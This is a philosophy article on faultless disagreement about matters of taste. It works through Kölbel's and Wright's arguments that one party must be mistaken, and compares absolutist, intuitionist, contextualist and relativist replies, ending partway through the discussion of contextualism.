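# Faultless disagreement about taste, and whether settling it changes beliefs or evaluative dispositions

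## What a dispute about taste is

A dispute about taste is a disagreement over whether something is delicious, funny, beautiful or the like, in which each person's verdict seems to follow from what that person enjoys. Such disputes interest philosophers and linguists because the parties seem to contradict each other, yet neither seems to be wrong, and these two impressions are hard to reconcile. Philosophers call a disagreement faultless when neither party has made a mistake. Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* adds that one party must believe a proposition and the other its negation. A short proof seems to show that nothing could meet that definition.

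Suppose that Nora and Leo share a plate of sushi. Nora says it is delicious. "No, it isn't," says Leo, who finds it revolting. Both have eaten sushi many times, are in good health, and mean what they say. Could it be that neither is wrong? A separate question is what changes if they come to agree. Suppose that a year later Leo calls sushi delicious too. His beliefs about sushi might have changed, as when someone learns that whales are mammals, or he might respond differently when he eats raw fish. The two questions are related, because if Leo's old verdict was a false belief, he has corrected an error, but if only his response has changed, it is much less clear that there was anything to correct.

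### Taste judgements and liking reports

"Sushi is delicious" is a taste judgement, a verdict on the thing itself, whether someone says it aloud or only thinks it. "I like sushi" is a liking report, a statement about the speaker's own response. People often move from one to the other, and with good reason. In *Assessment Sensitivity*, a book defending the idea that truth can be relative, MacFarlane (2014) proposes that speakers who know first-hand how something tastes roughly follow a rule of calling it tasty if and only if its flavour pleases them. Breaking the rule sounds bizarre, as when someone who has never been able to stand durian wonders aloud whether it might be tasty all the same.

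First-hand experience matters when judging whether a food is tasty. Even if a trusted critic tells you that fried rattlesnake tastes just like fried chicken, which you love, it would be odd for you to call rattlesnake tasty before trying it. People also do not trust a verdict they formed just after brushing their teeth, because at that moment they do not really know how the food tastes.

Taste judgements and reports of liking are similar, but they allow different replies. Leo can answer "Sushi is delicious" with "No, it isn't", but he can't sensibly answer "I like sushi" with "No, I don't". Lasersohn (2005) gives a parallel example in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, a paper that set off much of the recent debate among linguists. John says "I'm a doctor", and Mary replies "No, I'm not a doctor!" Her "No" doesn't contradict him, because each of them has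 spoken only about himself or herself. People also argue for taste judgements, which they seldom do for reports of liking. Someone who thinks Brussels sprouts are horrible may protest that they taste like grass and that the bitterness drowns out everything else. These differences show that speakers treat a taste judgement as something another person can deny, though they don't prove that it states anything beyond the speaker's liking.

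A taste judgement also differs from an opinion on a matter of fact. Lasersohn points out that a diner who tastes a chili and concludes that it contains pork has formed an opinion, but there is a fact about whether it does, and the cook could supply it. The cook does not seem able to settle whether the chili is tasty.

People sometimes make taste judgements on another's behalf. Stephenson's *A Parallel Account of Epistemic Modals and Predicates of Personal Taste* gives the case of Sam, whom a friend asks about a new brand of cat food. Sam says he thinks it's tasty, because the cat has eaten a lot of it. Everyone present may know that Sam does not eat cat food. Lasersohn calls a speaker's perspective autocentric when they judge from their own point of view and exocentric when they judge from someone else's. Speakers can make an exocentric judgement without having tasted anything. Sam's judgement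 is in effect a factual claim about the cat, which he supports with evidence. It would be false if the cat had eaten the food only because it was starving.

The wording does not always show which kind is meant. Beddor observes in *Subjective Disagreement* that "Ava thinks the puppy chow is tasty" can mean that she thinks her dog likes it or, more surprisingly, that she likes it herself. If one person calls the cat food tasty for the cat and another calls it disgusting for herself, they do not disagree. The puzzle about faultlessness concerns autocentric judgements.

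### Being in disagreement and having a disagreement

The verb "disagree" can describe a state or an activity. People are in a state of disagreement when their views conflict, even if they have never heard of each other. MacFarlane's example is the ancient Greeks and the ancient Indians, who were in disagreement about whether to burn or bury the dead before Herodotus and other travellers made the difference known. Wyatt, in *How to Canberra-plan disagreement*, illustrates the activity with Stephen, who is in England explaining to an interviewer why Henry is wrong to think the earth is 6,000 years old, while Henry is asleep in the United States. Both men are in the state of disagreement, but only Stephen is engaged in the activity. People can also engage in the activity without being in the state, as when somebody plays devil's advocate against a view she shares.

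People can disagree about taste without saying so. In one of Beddor's examples, Ava and Bert are on a first date. Ava finds the snails delicious and Bert finds them disgusting, but neither says anything. They still seem to disagree about whether the snails are tasty. Beddor shows that we can't explain this by saying they would quarrel if the subject came up. A contrarian would quarrel with you even if he shared all your opinions, and a sycophant would say he agreed with you even if he hated the food.

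Nora and Leo can therefore quickly end the activity by changing the subject or being polite, but such a truce leaves the state unchanged. They settle the dispute when their verdicts no longer conflict.

### Beliefs, attitudes and dispositions

A belief is a state, not an act. It lasts for a time, and its content can be true or false, as with Leo's belief that sushi contains rice. When philosophers contrast attitudes with beliefs, they use "attitude" for states such as liking, preferring or approving. In *Facts and Values*, a collection of essays on how people use words like "good", Stevenson (1963) applies the term to any psychological disposition of being for or against something, so a lifelong hatred and a wish to dine early both count as attitudes.

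A narrower notion is useful for disputes about food: an evaluative disposition, which is a standing tendency to like or dislike a thing on encountering it. Nora has this disposition towards sushi even when she is asleep, or when she has eaten a large dinner and doesn't want any. Her appetite changes within an evening, but her disposition may stay the same for decades. It may also change without her noticing because she has not eaten sushi for years.

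A speaker can also be wrong about her own disposition. In another of Beddor's variations on the dinner, Bert enjoys the taste of snails but is deluded into thinking he loathes it. Before he takes a bite, he believes that the snails are not tasty, while Ava believes that they are. His verdict matches his false belief about himself rather than his actual disposition. If he then eats one with pleasure and changes his verdict, he has discovered a liking he already had. An observer who heard only his verdicts before and after could not tell this from a case in which his palate had changed.

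Beddor uses the example against the theory that every taste disagreement is a clash of likes and dislikes, since Ava and Bert enjoy the same taste and still disagree. The example may not count for much against that theory, because Bert's verdict is not based on how the snails taste to him, and by MacFarlane's first-hand rule it is at best a defective taste judgement. But the example shows that believing one dislikes something is a different state from disliking it.

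Stevenson makes the same distinction for beliefs about other people's attitudes. Two observers who dispute whether most voters will favour a new tax have opposed beliefs about the voters' attitudes, but their own attitudes to the tax need not be opposed, just as two people can have opposed beliefs about head colds without having opposed head colds.

### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

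These distinctions underlie Stevenson's division of disagreements into two kinds. Two people disagree in belief when they hold incompatible beliefs and neither is content to leave the other's belief unchallenged, as when doctors disagree about the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other favours less or opposes, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude as it is. This happens, for example, when two friends want to have dinner together and one proposes a restaurant that the other dislikes.

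Most real arguments about value involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. When a union says that a company ought to pay higher wages and the company refuses, they may disagree about the cost of living or the firm's profits, and they also have opposed attitudes to a rise. Stevenson argues that the attitudes dominate, because they determine which facts are relevant and when the argument is over. The company may truthfully point out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, but the union will dismiss the point because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude. If the company comes to favour the higher wage, the union stops arguing, even though the two sides still disagree about the cost of living. If they agreed on every fact anyone had raised but the company still opposed the rise, neither would consider the dispute settled.

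Stevenson held that such a standoff is at least logically possible. Two people could share all their beliefs, make no error of logic or induction, overlook no relevant evidence, and still differ in attitude because of temperament or upbringing. He declined to say how often this happens. Disputes about food look like everyday instances. Wyatt describes two diners who must choose between natto, a dish of fermented soybeans, and kimchi. They may agree about which is slipperier, saltier, more popular in Japan and better for the digestion, yet one still prefers the natto and the other the kimchi. An absolutist, who thinks a taste judgement is true or false for everyone, would reply that the diners have not agreed on all the facts, since they have left out which dish is tastier. The example cannot refute that reply, but it does show that the conflict can remain when the diners agree on every other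 fact about the dishes.

It is harder to say what makes two attitudes conflict. Stevenson also says that people disagree in attitude when their attitudes cannot both be satisfied. That fits the friends choosing a restaurant but not Nora and Leo, because Nora can eat the sushi and Leo can leave it, and both have what they want. His requirement that neither party be content with the other's attitude does not fit them either. Beddor's Ava may shrug at Bert's disgust and think "To each his own", and she would still seem to disagree with him about the snails.

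MacFarlane's idea of non-cotenable states fits better. Two states of mind are non-cotenable when a rational person who has one could not adopt the other without giving up the first. Beliefs can be non-cotenable. George, who thinks all bankers are rich, cannot take on Sally's belief that Vern is a poor banker and keep his own. Degrees of confidence can be too, as when one forecaster puts the chance of rain at 70 per cent and another at 80. The same is true of likes and dislikes. If Jane likes Bob and Sarah hates him, they may believe all the same things about him, but Jane could not adopt Sarah's hatred and go on liking him without a kind of practical incoherence. Nora's and Leo's attitudes to sushi are non-cotenable in the same way, whether or not either of them minds the difference.

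Whether one person could coherently hold two desires is a separate question from whether two people with those desires can both get what they want. In MacFarlane's example, Alvin and Melvin both want to eat the same cupcake. Their desires are cotenable because they are the same desire, to eat that cupcake, but only one of them can succeed. Meg wants to eat only the frosting and Peg only the cake. No one could coherently want both for herself, yet Meg and Peg can easily share.

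Whether the diners' preferences conflict depends on how we describe them. Wyatt points out that the diner who likes natto prefers that *she* eat natto, and the diner who likes kimchi prefers that *he* eat kimchi. One person could hold both preferences, ordering natto for herself and hoping that her friend gets his kimchi. On that description, the preferences are cotenable and the diners don't disagree. Wyatt recovers the disagreement by removing the particular person from each preference. One diner then has a preference for eating natto over kimchi, the other has a preference for eating kimchi over natto, and nobody could coherently have both in her own case.

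The repair creates a problem. Suppose that Ava and Bert are sharing a taxi home, and she wants the front seat while he wants the back. If we leave the persons out of these desires, they clash too, although, as Beddor says of the example, there is intuitively no disagreement between Ava and Bert. Wyatt's account avoids this case because it applies only to matters of taste, but then something about taste has to explain why a clash of preferences is a disagreement there and not in the taxi. MacFarlane accepts that non-cotenable likings are one kind of disagreement. He doubts that disputes about taste involve only this kind, because people in them also say "That's false", which sounds like a reply to a belief.

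### Errors and misunderstandings

In a faultless disagreement, neither party is wrong, even excusably. Some disagreements resemble this but involve an error. For example, two people may hold contradictory but equally well-supported views about the age of the earth because one of them has misleading evidence. One of them is wrong, though neither is to blame. *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement* (2021) gives an example of a plainer fault, in which two people get different answers to the same calculation because one of them has slipped in the arithmetic or hit the wrong key on a phone.

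In other cases the parties are talking past each other. Abe, in Anchorage, calls Sarah's favourite bar local, and Sam, in Savannah, says that it is not. Each means local to his own city, and once they notice this, they have nothing to argue about. The same thing can happen with food even when both parties use their words in the same way. MacFarlane describes two people drinking from one bottle of Muscatel, a sweet wine. Ali has it with dessert and judges it tasty, while Ben has it with steak and finds it horrible. Their palates could be identical, and they do not seem to disagree, because each is judging the wine as an accompaniment to a different food.

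Taste judgements can also rest on ordinary mistakes. Kölbel imagines Bob, who thinks that Grace Kelly was prettier than the actress Mai Zetterling but has forgotten what Zetterling looked like. Looking at a photograph of her might change his mind and so correct an error. Kölbel therefore claims only that some disagreements about taste can be faultless. In support, he notes that when two people disagree about how many people are in a room, they assume that at least one of them is mistaken, and they look into it further if they care about the answer. When they disagree about whether sardines are tasty, they don't assume this. Kölbel thinks this practice is worth preserving, but the practice alone cannot show that both parties are right about the sardines.

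## The proof that one party must be wrong

Nora and Leo seem to have a faultless disagreement as Kölbel defines it, because their beliefs about sushi contradict each other and each seems to have the view he or she ought to have. Yet Kölbel also sets out the proof that one of them must have made a mistake.

### Kölbel's proof

The proof needs two premises besides logic. The first is the schema "it is true that p if and only if p", where p can be any statement. For example, it is true that sushi contains rice if and only if sushi contains rice. The second is that it is a mistake to believe a proposition that is not true. Kölbel uses "mistake" in a mild sense, to mean that there is a reason against holding an untrue belief, though other reasons might outweigh it.

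1. Nora believes that sushi is delicious.
2. Leo believes that sushi is not delicious.
3. Suppose that sushi is delicious.
4. Then it is not true that sushi is not delicious.
5. So Leo has made a mistake.
6. Suppose instead that sushi is not delicious.
7. Then it is not true that sushi is delicious.
8. So Nora has made a mistake.
9. Therefore either Nora or Leo has made a mistake.

Lines 4 and 7 follow from the schema, and lines 5 and 8 from the principle about mistakes. Line 9 follows if one of the two suppositions must hold. The argument isn't specific to sushi, so it applies to every disagreement.

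Kölbel shows that denying that truth applies to matters of taste does not block the proof, because we can restate the principle about mistakes without mentioning truth: if not-p, then it is a mistake to believe that p. Suppose again that sushi is delicious. Then it is not the case that sushi is not delicious, so Leo, who believes that sushi is not delicious, has made a mistake. The other half of the proof works the same way. So an expressivist who refuses to call taste judgements true, but still lets people reason with them, must also answer the proof.

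The principle about mistakes is hard to give up altogether. Kölbel discusses an argument by the philosopher Huw Price, who imagines a community in which nobody thinks it is a mistake to assert something untrue. When two members contradicted each other, neither would have reason to think anyone was wrong, so they would have little reason to compare their evidence and would lose the chance to correct each other's errors. They would soon adopt the principle. Kölbel accepts this but thinks that people make exceptions. A teacher corrects a child who miscounts the chairs in a room, but lets the child believe that chocolate ice cream is delicious even if the teacher thinks it isn't. Kölbel avoids the proof's conclusion by making truth relative to a person's perspective.

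### The Simple Deduction

Someone who thinks there is no fact of the matter about sushi could reject line 9 of Kölbel's proof, which assumes that sushi is either delicious or not. In *On Being in a Quandary*, Wright (2001) discusses what he calls the Simple Deduction, an argument that avoids this assumption. The logicians Stewart Shapiro and William Taschek first put forward the argument in 1996. For Nora and Leo it runs as follows.

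1. Nora accepts that sushi is delicious.
2. Leo accepts that sushi is not delicious.
3. Suppose that neither of them is making a mistake.
4. Suppose also that sushi is delicious.
5. Then Leo is making a mistake.
6. This contradicts line 3. So if line 3 holds, sushi is not delicious.
7. But then Nora is making a mistake.
8. This contradicts line 3 as well. So it is not the case that neither of them is making a mistake.

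The argument requires only that people can believe, deny and suppose for the sake of argument that sushi is delicious, and they plainly do all three. It doesn't assume that sushi is either delicious or not. Its conclusion, in line 8, is that the two parties are not both free of mistakes. This is slightly weaker than Kölbel's conclusion that one or the other has made a mistake, although the two are equivalent in classical logic.

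### What a rescue has to preserve

In *Intuitionism, Realism, Relativism and Rhubarb* (2006), Wright takes the ordinary view of taste disputes to combine three claims, and he later added a fourth. Together, the four claims are a good test for any reply to the proofs.

One party must accept exactly what the other denies. Wright sets a stricter requirement in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement*, where a disagreement is genuine only if each party, if rational, would treat a reason to think the other is judging correctly as a reason to think their own judgment is mistaken.

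A disagreement is faultless only if neither party is at fault, either in how they reached their view or in the view itself. One kind of fault can occur without the other. A man with tinnitus may believe that the kettle is whistling and happen to be right, although all he hears is the ringing in his ears. Someone can also reason well and reach a false conclusion.

The parties must also be entitled to stay confident when they learn that they disagree. If two friends work out a tip in their heads and get different amounts, each should become less sure. Nora seems to have no such reason to doubt that sushi is delicious when she hears that Leo hates it.

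Wright later added a parity requirement. Nora and Leo must each be able to regard the other's opinion as no worse than their own. It is not enough for an onlooker to see that neither is at fault. People seem to mean something like parity when they say "your opinion is as good as mine".

### Accepting that someone is wrong

A plain absolutist accepts the proofs and concludes that either Nora or Leo is wrong about sushi, even if nobody can ever find out which. This view keeps the contradiction and gives up faultlessness. It also threatens their right to stay confident, because, as Wright points out, neither has any reason to think that their own palate reveals what is really delicious. Wright considers a milder version, based on an idea that goes back to Hume, on which what is delicious is whatever well-qualified judges find delicious. He objects that people do not really believe in qualified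 judges of basic taste, and that either Nora or Leo would still be wrong.

The absolutist can reply that disagreements about taste only seem faultless, and try to explain why they seem so. Doerfler attempts this for the word "funny" in *A Comedy of Errors*. He is answering MacFarlane, who objects that if there were one truth about comedy, most of us would have to be "humor-blind", as some people are colour-blind, because we disagree about it so much.

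Doerfler first explains why these disputes are so hard to resolve. Suppose Bob and David watch a film together, and Bob finds it hilarious because he sees something subversive beneath its silly plot. David didn't notice this and wasn't amused. He may come to think Bob is probably right and that he himself was too tired to follow. But he still isn't in a position to say the film is funny until he watches it again and finds it funny. If this is how judgements of comedy work, argument alone will often fail to produce agreement even when one person is right. Doerfler explains why people disagree so much by pointing to things like drink, which can make a good judge laugh at something unfunny or miss a good joke.

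His account shows that stubborn disagreement is not in itself evidence against a single truth. But it works best when one party could have missed something, such as a hidden theme in a film. Leo has eaten sushi many times, sober and in good health, and it is hard to say what he could have overlooked. The absolutist would have to say that either his palate or Nora's is defective, but can point to nothing that would show which.

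### Blameless error

Another absolutist reply is that someone is wrong but nobody is to blame. Nora and Leo have each tasted sushi properly and drawn the conclusion that their experience supports. One of them still has a false belief, but not one that he or she should have avoided. Kölbel calls this position mitigated realism and finds it, in effect, in Wright's earlier book *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). Its advantage over plain absolutism is that it can distinguish disagreements about taste from disagreements about arithmetic, in which at least one person must have been careless or misinformed.

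Kölbel objects that the position makes the truth about taste very strange. By hypothesis, both parties understand the question, have all the relevant evidence and reason without error, yet one of them ends up with a false belief. It is then unclear in what sense that person's method was flawless. If the evidence was not good enough to settle the matter, a careful thinker should not have formed an opinion.

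Kölbel claims only that no truth can contradict the results of a flawless method, not that people can discover every truth. As a general claim this is open to doubt, because good methods sometimes mislead people about ordinary facts, for instance when someone has planted false evidence. But further investigation could in principle expose the false evidence. With sushi there seems to be nothing further to investigate, so his objection is strongest in the cases that blameless error was meant to explain.

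Anyone who thinks that truths about taste must be knowable has an additional problem. If sushi is delicious, Leo has failed to know something that he could have known, and if it is not, Nora has. So one of them has fallen short as a knower and not just been unlucky. Wright adds that being blameless would not entitle them to stay confident. Once Nora accepts that one of them has a false belief, she has to admit that it could as well be hers.

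Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, gives the most developed defence of this kind. He argues that the faultlessness we find in disputes about taste is compatible with realism, and concludes tentatively that realism about taste is, at least in some cases, far more plausible than most philosophers believe. As Palmira explains in *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement*, Schafer proposes a rule for forming beliefs about art: when you respond to a work in a certain way, other things being equal, form the corresponding belief about it. Bill looks at Kandinsky's *Compositions* with pleasure and concludes that they are beautiful, while Annie gets no pleasure from them and concludes that they are not. Both have followed the rule, so neither is at fault, although one of them believes something false. The proposal improves on a bare appeal to blamelessness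 because it explains how two people with different sensibilities can reach opposite verdicts by the same good method.

Palmira objects that the same reasoning makes ordinary perceptual disagreements faultless. Two people look out at a courtyard. One sees a tree, but the other doesn't, because a demon has tampered with her perception. She trusts her eyes, as anyone should, so she too has reached a false belief by following a good rule. Baker (2014), in *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*, gives a more everyday example. Dave thinks a pint of milk costs 50p at the local shop, because it did until yesterday, while Eve knows that it now costs 60p. Both have good reasons for their beliefs, but nobody would call this a faultless disagreement.

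Schafer's defenders could reply that new information affects these cases differently from taste. Dave will change his mind when he sees the price, and the woman at the window would stop trusting her eyes if she learned about the demon. Annie, by contrast, can learn all about Bill's different sensibility and still think Kandinsky's paintings ugly. This difference is real, but it is awkward for a realist. If there is one truth about the paintings, learning that an equally attentive person responds in the opposite way ought to make Annie wonder how reliable her own response is. Schafer's rule covers what she should believe when she looks at a painting, but it does not explain why she may go on believing it after she has met Bill.

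### Absolute truth with gaps

Baker and Robson, in *An Absolutist Theory of Faultless Disagreement in Aesthetics*, try to remove the error altogether while keeping truth the same for everyone. Borrowing Hume's idea of ideal critics, they hold that an aesthetic judgement is true if every ideal critic who reaches a verdict on it would accept it, and false if every such critic would reject it. If the ideal critics are divided, the judgement is neither true nor false. For example, if some prefer Mozart to Beethoven and others prefer Beethoven, neither "Mozart is better" nor its negation is true.

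This alone would make matters worse, since both parties would now believe something untrue. Baker and Robson therefore also change the principle about mistakes, proposing that an aesthetic belief is a mistake only if no ideal critic would hold it. The lovers of Mozart and of Beethoven are then both faultless, and each can see that the other is. The theory also limits which opinions are faultless. Baker observes that someone who ranks the nursery rhyme "Three Blind Mice" above Beethoven's Fifth Symphony does not seem faultless, and presumably no ideal critic would share that opinion.

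A person who understands the theory will often know that her own belief is not true, so she needs a reason to keep it. Baker answers that she has learned only that the judgement is optional, because some ideal critic would disagree with it. But she must then be willing to say "Mozart is better, though it isn't true that he is", which breaks the schema linking "it is true that p" with p. Baker and Robson also concede that two people who know they are faultless would still disagree, but that it may be irrational for them to argue. Extending the theory to sushi would require ideal critics of sushi. Baker suggests that such critics would differ widely, which fits the impression that most disputes about food are faultless. But anyone who shares Wright's doubts about qualified judges of basic taste will not accept that these critics exist.

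### Changing the logic

Wright once thought that the best reply was to look again at the conclusion of the Simple Deduction, which is that it is not the case that neither party is mistaken. We have to cancel a double negation to get from there to "either Nora is mistaken or Leo is". Classical logic always permits this, but intuitionistic logic, which some mathematicians and philosophers prefer, does not. An intuitionist can therefore agree that Nora and Leo cannot both be right without agreeing that one of them in particular is wrong.

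Wright's case for adopting this logic for sushi begins with mathematics. Intuitionists hold that a mathematical statement is true only if it is provable in principle. His example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, which nobody had proved or refuted when he was writing. If truth requires the possibility of proof, and we do not know that a proof or a refutation is possible, then we have no right to insist that the conjecture is either true or false. Intuitionists do not claim, however, that it has some third status.

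Wright thinks that taste is similar in both respects. People find it absurd that sushi might be delicious although nobody could ever tell, and we have no guarantee that every dispute about taste has a side that is right. He calls a question a quandary when we do not know the answer, do not know how to find it, and have no reason to think that it can be found. Kölbel objects that whether sardines are tasty is not a quandary, since people easily make up their minds about it. Wright replies that he is describing questions of taste as a class. Someone may have firm opinions about many foods and still have no grounds for thinking that every such question has an answer that people could know.

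This reply explains well why Nora may stay confident. She was in danger of thinking "one of us has made a mistake, and it could as well be me". If she has no independent reason to think that either of them has made a mistake, she need not worry that the mistake is hers. Wright contrasts her with a scientist who keeps one of two equally successful theories. The scientist may be entitled to keep the theory because having some theory is better than having none, but must still accept that at least one of the two is false.

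The intuitionist reply is weaker on faultlessness. Kölbel objects that when an absolutist says one party is wrong, the intuitionist cannot deny it and can only keep silent. Wright partly agrees. An intuitionist can reject the absolutist's picture of hidden facts about rhubarb or sushi, but still cannot say that neither party is mistaken, because the Simple Deduction rules that out.

Parity is the decisive problem. A bystander with no view about sushi can decline to say that anyone has made a mistake, but Nora thinks that sushi is delicious, so she must think that Leo's opinion is false and that he is mistaken. Leo must think the same about her. As Wright came to accept in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement*, intuitionistic logic makes tolerance possible only for people who stay out of the dispute.

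### "False" without fault

Wright's 2021 proposal is also meant to give Nora and Leo this tolerance. Nora has to call Leo's opinion false, but that makes it worse than hers only if being false is a defect. Wright argues that falsity need not be a defect in matters of basic taste.

Wright starts from a modest idea of what it takes for statements to be true or false. People must be able to deny them, believe them and use them after words like "if", and there must be accepted standards for asserting them and taking them back. Any statements that meet these conditions will fit the schema "'P' is true if and only if P". He thinks this schema captures nearly all of the concept of truth, but that what a statement's truth consists in can vary with the subject. A true statement about how many chairs are in a room represents the room accurately. But there may be nothing for a statement about whether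 sushi is delicious to represent, and calling it true may do no more than endorse it. If so, Nora merely records her disagreement when she calls Leo's opinion false.

Wright therefore finds no flaw in the logic of the Simple Deduction, which shows that Nora and Leo cannot both avoid a false opinion. But this does not show that either is at fault, because in this area a person can hold a false opinion without fault. In Kölbel's terms, Wright rejects the principle that it is a mistake to believe what is untrue, but only for matters like taste. He must also reject the version without the word "true".

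Kölbel considers a restriction of this kind and resists it. He says that surely we do not want to allow that someone could believe sardines are tasty when they are not, and still make no mistake. Each of us tries to get such things right. Wright can answer that people have other standards to meet. For example, Nora would be at fault if she called sushi delicious without ever having tasted it, or if she refused to take back her verdict after learning that a cold had ruined her sense of taste.

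Wright also has to answer an argument of his own from *Truth and Objectivity*. Someone who has never eaten sushi is not entitled to say that it is delicious or that it isn't. But by the schema, if "sushi is delicious" is not true, then "sushi is not delicious" is true. Being true is therefore different from being something one is entitled to assert. Wright had concluded that truth must be a further standard for statements to meet, which would mean that falsity is always a failing. He now thinks that people's standards for asserting statements, denying them, staying neutral on them and retracting them are enough to explain the difference.

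On this account, two people disagree faultlessly when three conditions hold. Each is entitled to their verdict, usually because of how the thing tastes to them. No further information would oblige either to withdraw it. And there is no other standard of correctness, such as accurate representation, that one of the verdicts must fail.

### Why people say "it is delicious"

If a verdict on sushi does not represent a fact about sushi, why do people not just say that they like it? Wright approaches the question by looking at how people use the two kinds of statement. Liking something normally entitles a person to call it delicious. But the taste judgement is the stronger claim, and people often fall back on saying only that they like the thing. For example, Filippo might say that the sushi is delicious, notice that everyone else at the table regrets ordering it, and then say, "Well, I am enjoying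 it at any rate."

Wright lists four kinds of consideration that can defeat a taste judgement without defeating the report of liking. One is instability. If you enjoy bridge on some evenings and are bored by it on others, for no reason you can identify, you can say that you are enjoying it tonight but not that bridge is fun. Another is a lack of agreement, as in Filippo's case. More important values may also override a response. When the comedian Tommy Cooper slid down the stage curtain during a trick, most of his audience laughed, until they realised that he was having a fatal heart attack. They had been amused by something that was not funny. Finally, the speaker may be in an unusual condition, such as being drunk or having taste buds damaged by chemotherapy.

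The four do not apply equally to every word. Wright doubts that moral considerations defeat the claim that something is "delicious" in the way they defeat the claim that something is "funny". Learning how farmers produce foie gras may make someone refuse to eat it or campaign against it, but does not clearly show that it isn't delicious.

These defeaters suggest what taste judgements are for. People enjoy many things more in company, and their responses are often similar. They can educate their palates, study what causes a pleasure and learn to produce it, as cooks do. It is therefore useful to be able to present a response as one that others might share and can rely on, not just as the speaker's own. People say "I like it" to report their own response, but when they say "It is delicious" they invite others to expect the same pleasure, and they withdraw the judgement when they find that the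 invitation was misleading.

Wright says that a *substantial* lack of agreement often defeats a taste judgement, which is hard to reconcile with the right to stay confident. Nora can presumably ignore Leo if he is the only one who dislikes sushi. But if half the people she knows find it revolting, then on Wright's account she may have to say only that she likes it, and those who called it disgusting may have to say only that they dislike it. If they all do so, no taste judgements remain to contradict each other. His account therefore allows for disagreements with a few dissenters more easily than disagreements about foods that divide people evenly, although the latter seem just as faultless.

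### Whether a disagreement remains

Wright's test doesn't clearly settle whether Nora still disagrees with Leo if she calls his opinion false but finds nothing wrong with it. The test requires that a reason for Nora to think Leo is judging correctly also be a reason for her to think she is mistaken. If "correctly" means "truly", they pass easily, because by the schema a reason to think Leo's opinion is true is a reason to think that sushi is not delicious, and so that Nora's opinion is false. But "correctly" might instead mean "as the standards for taste judgements require". Nora knows that Leo finds sushi revolting and that these standards therefore entitle him to his verdict, which gives her no reason to change hers. So they disagree by Wright's test only if we read "correctly" in the first sense, in which being incorrect is no failing.

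Zouhar (2014), in *In Search of Faultless Disagreement*, requires more than this. When Ann says that the Sun revolves around the Earth and Ben denies it, Ben believes the opposite and also thinks that Ann's belief represents things inaccurately. Zouhar argues that without some such condition, believing contradictory propositions is not enough for disagreement. On Wright's account, Nora does not think that Leo has represented anything inaccurately, so by Zouhar's standard they do not disagree.

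Wright can reply that Zouhar has taken his standard from disputes about facts, so it is unsurprising if disputes about taste fall short of it. The weaker idea of non-cotenable states still applies, since Nora could not adopt Leo's verdict without giving up her own. But she also could not adopt his liking without giving up her own, as MacFarlane's example of Jane and Sarah showed. Wright needs the clash of verdicts to be more than the clash of likings behind it.

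His account of what taste judgements are for could supply the difference. When Nora calls sushi delicious, she proposes it as something for others to enjoy, and when Leo says it isn't delicious, he rejects her proposal. He could not do that just by reporting his own dislike, because she can accept that report without taking anything back. On this account, they disagree about whether to treat sushi as a shared pleasure. People can have reasons to argue about that even when they think nobody has made an error, much as friends can argue about where to have dinner.

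## Taste judgements as beliefs whose truth depends on a standard

Wright accepts that either Nora or Leo has a false opinion, but denies that this is a fault. Other philosophers think the problem comes from asking whether their opinions are true without specifying a standard of taste. A person's standard here is the set of dispositions that determines which flavours please them. Nora's standard favours sushi and Leo's does not. Contextualists and relativists both hold that the truth of a taste judgement depends on such a standard, but they disagree about how.

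### Three sets of truth conditions

Contextualists compare "delicious" with words like "ready". Alice may be ready to run a mile but not ready for an exam, so when someone says "Alice is ready", hearers have to work out what for. Contextualists think "Sushi is delicious" is incomplete in the same way, and that when Nora says it, she is saying that sushi tastes good by her standard. People sometimes spell out the missing part, as in "tasty to me" or "tasty for teenagers". Nobody says that a man is "five feet tall for a teenager", which suggests that "five feet tall" is already complete.

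Relativists hold that Nora says that sushi is delicious, and that Leo denies exactly that. The standard is not part of the proposition they dispute, but the proposition is true or false only relative to a standard. Some philosophers treat time in the same way. They hold that a single proposition, that Joe is sitting, can be true at two o'clock and false at three. Relativists similarly hold that the proposition that sushi is delicious is true by Nora's standard and false by Leo's.

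To tell whether Nora was right to believe it, we also need to know which standard counts. MacFarlane calls a belief or assertion accurate when its content is true by the standard that matters for judging it. Relativists give two accounts of which standard that is. Speaker relativists think it is always the standard of the person who holds the belief or makes the assertion. (MacFarlane calls their view nonindexical contextualism, and others call it moderate relativism.) Assessor relativists, who include MacFarlane and, on the usual reading, Lasersohn, think it is the standard of whoever is judging the belief or assertion, so accuracy can differ from one judge to another.

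Suppose that a person X says "Sushi is delicious". The three views give these conditions:

- **Contextualism:** what X says is true if and only if sushi tastes good by X's standard.
- **Speaker relativism:** X's assertion is accurate if and only if the proposition that sushi is delicious is true by X's standard.
- **Assessor relativism:** X's assertion is accurate as assessed by Y if and only if the proposition that sushi is delicious is true by Y's standard.

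Applied to Nora and Leo, they give the following results.

| View | Does Leo deny what Nora asserts? | Is Nora right? | Is Leo right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualism | No | Yes, whoever is judging | Yes, whoever is judging |
| Speaker relativism | Yes | Yes, whoever is judging | Yes, whoever is judging |
| Assessor relativism | Yes | By Nora's lights, but not by Leo's | By Leo's lights, but not by Nora's |

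The two kinds of relativism are easy to confuse because both let Nora say "That's false" to Leo. On either view, she judges whether a proposition is true by her own standard. But a speaker relativist thinks she can add that Leo's belief is accurate. Similarly, someone can say at noon that it is false that it is night without faulting a person who said at midnight that it was night. An assessor relativist thinks Nora must also call Leo's belief inaccurate. On this view, another diner who loves sushi must side with Nora too, and one who hates it must side with Leo.

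### How contextualism loses the disagreement

Kölbel's proof that one party must be wrong assumes that Nora and Leo believe contradictory propositions. Contextualists deny this, so on their view the proof does not apply. Their view also explains why people feel entitled to call a food delicious just because they like it.

On this view, though, Nora and Leo no longer seem to disagree. In *Relativism and Disagreement*, MacFarlane (2006) compares them to two people, one who says "My name is John" and another who says "My name is not John". If Nora has said only that sushi suits her palate, Leo should be able to answer "I agree, but it isn't delicious to me", which sounds terrible.

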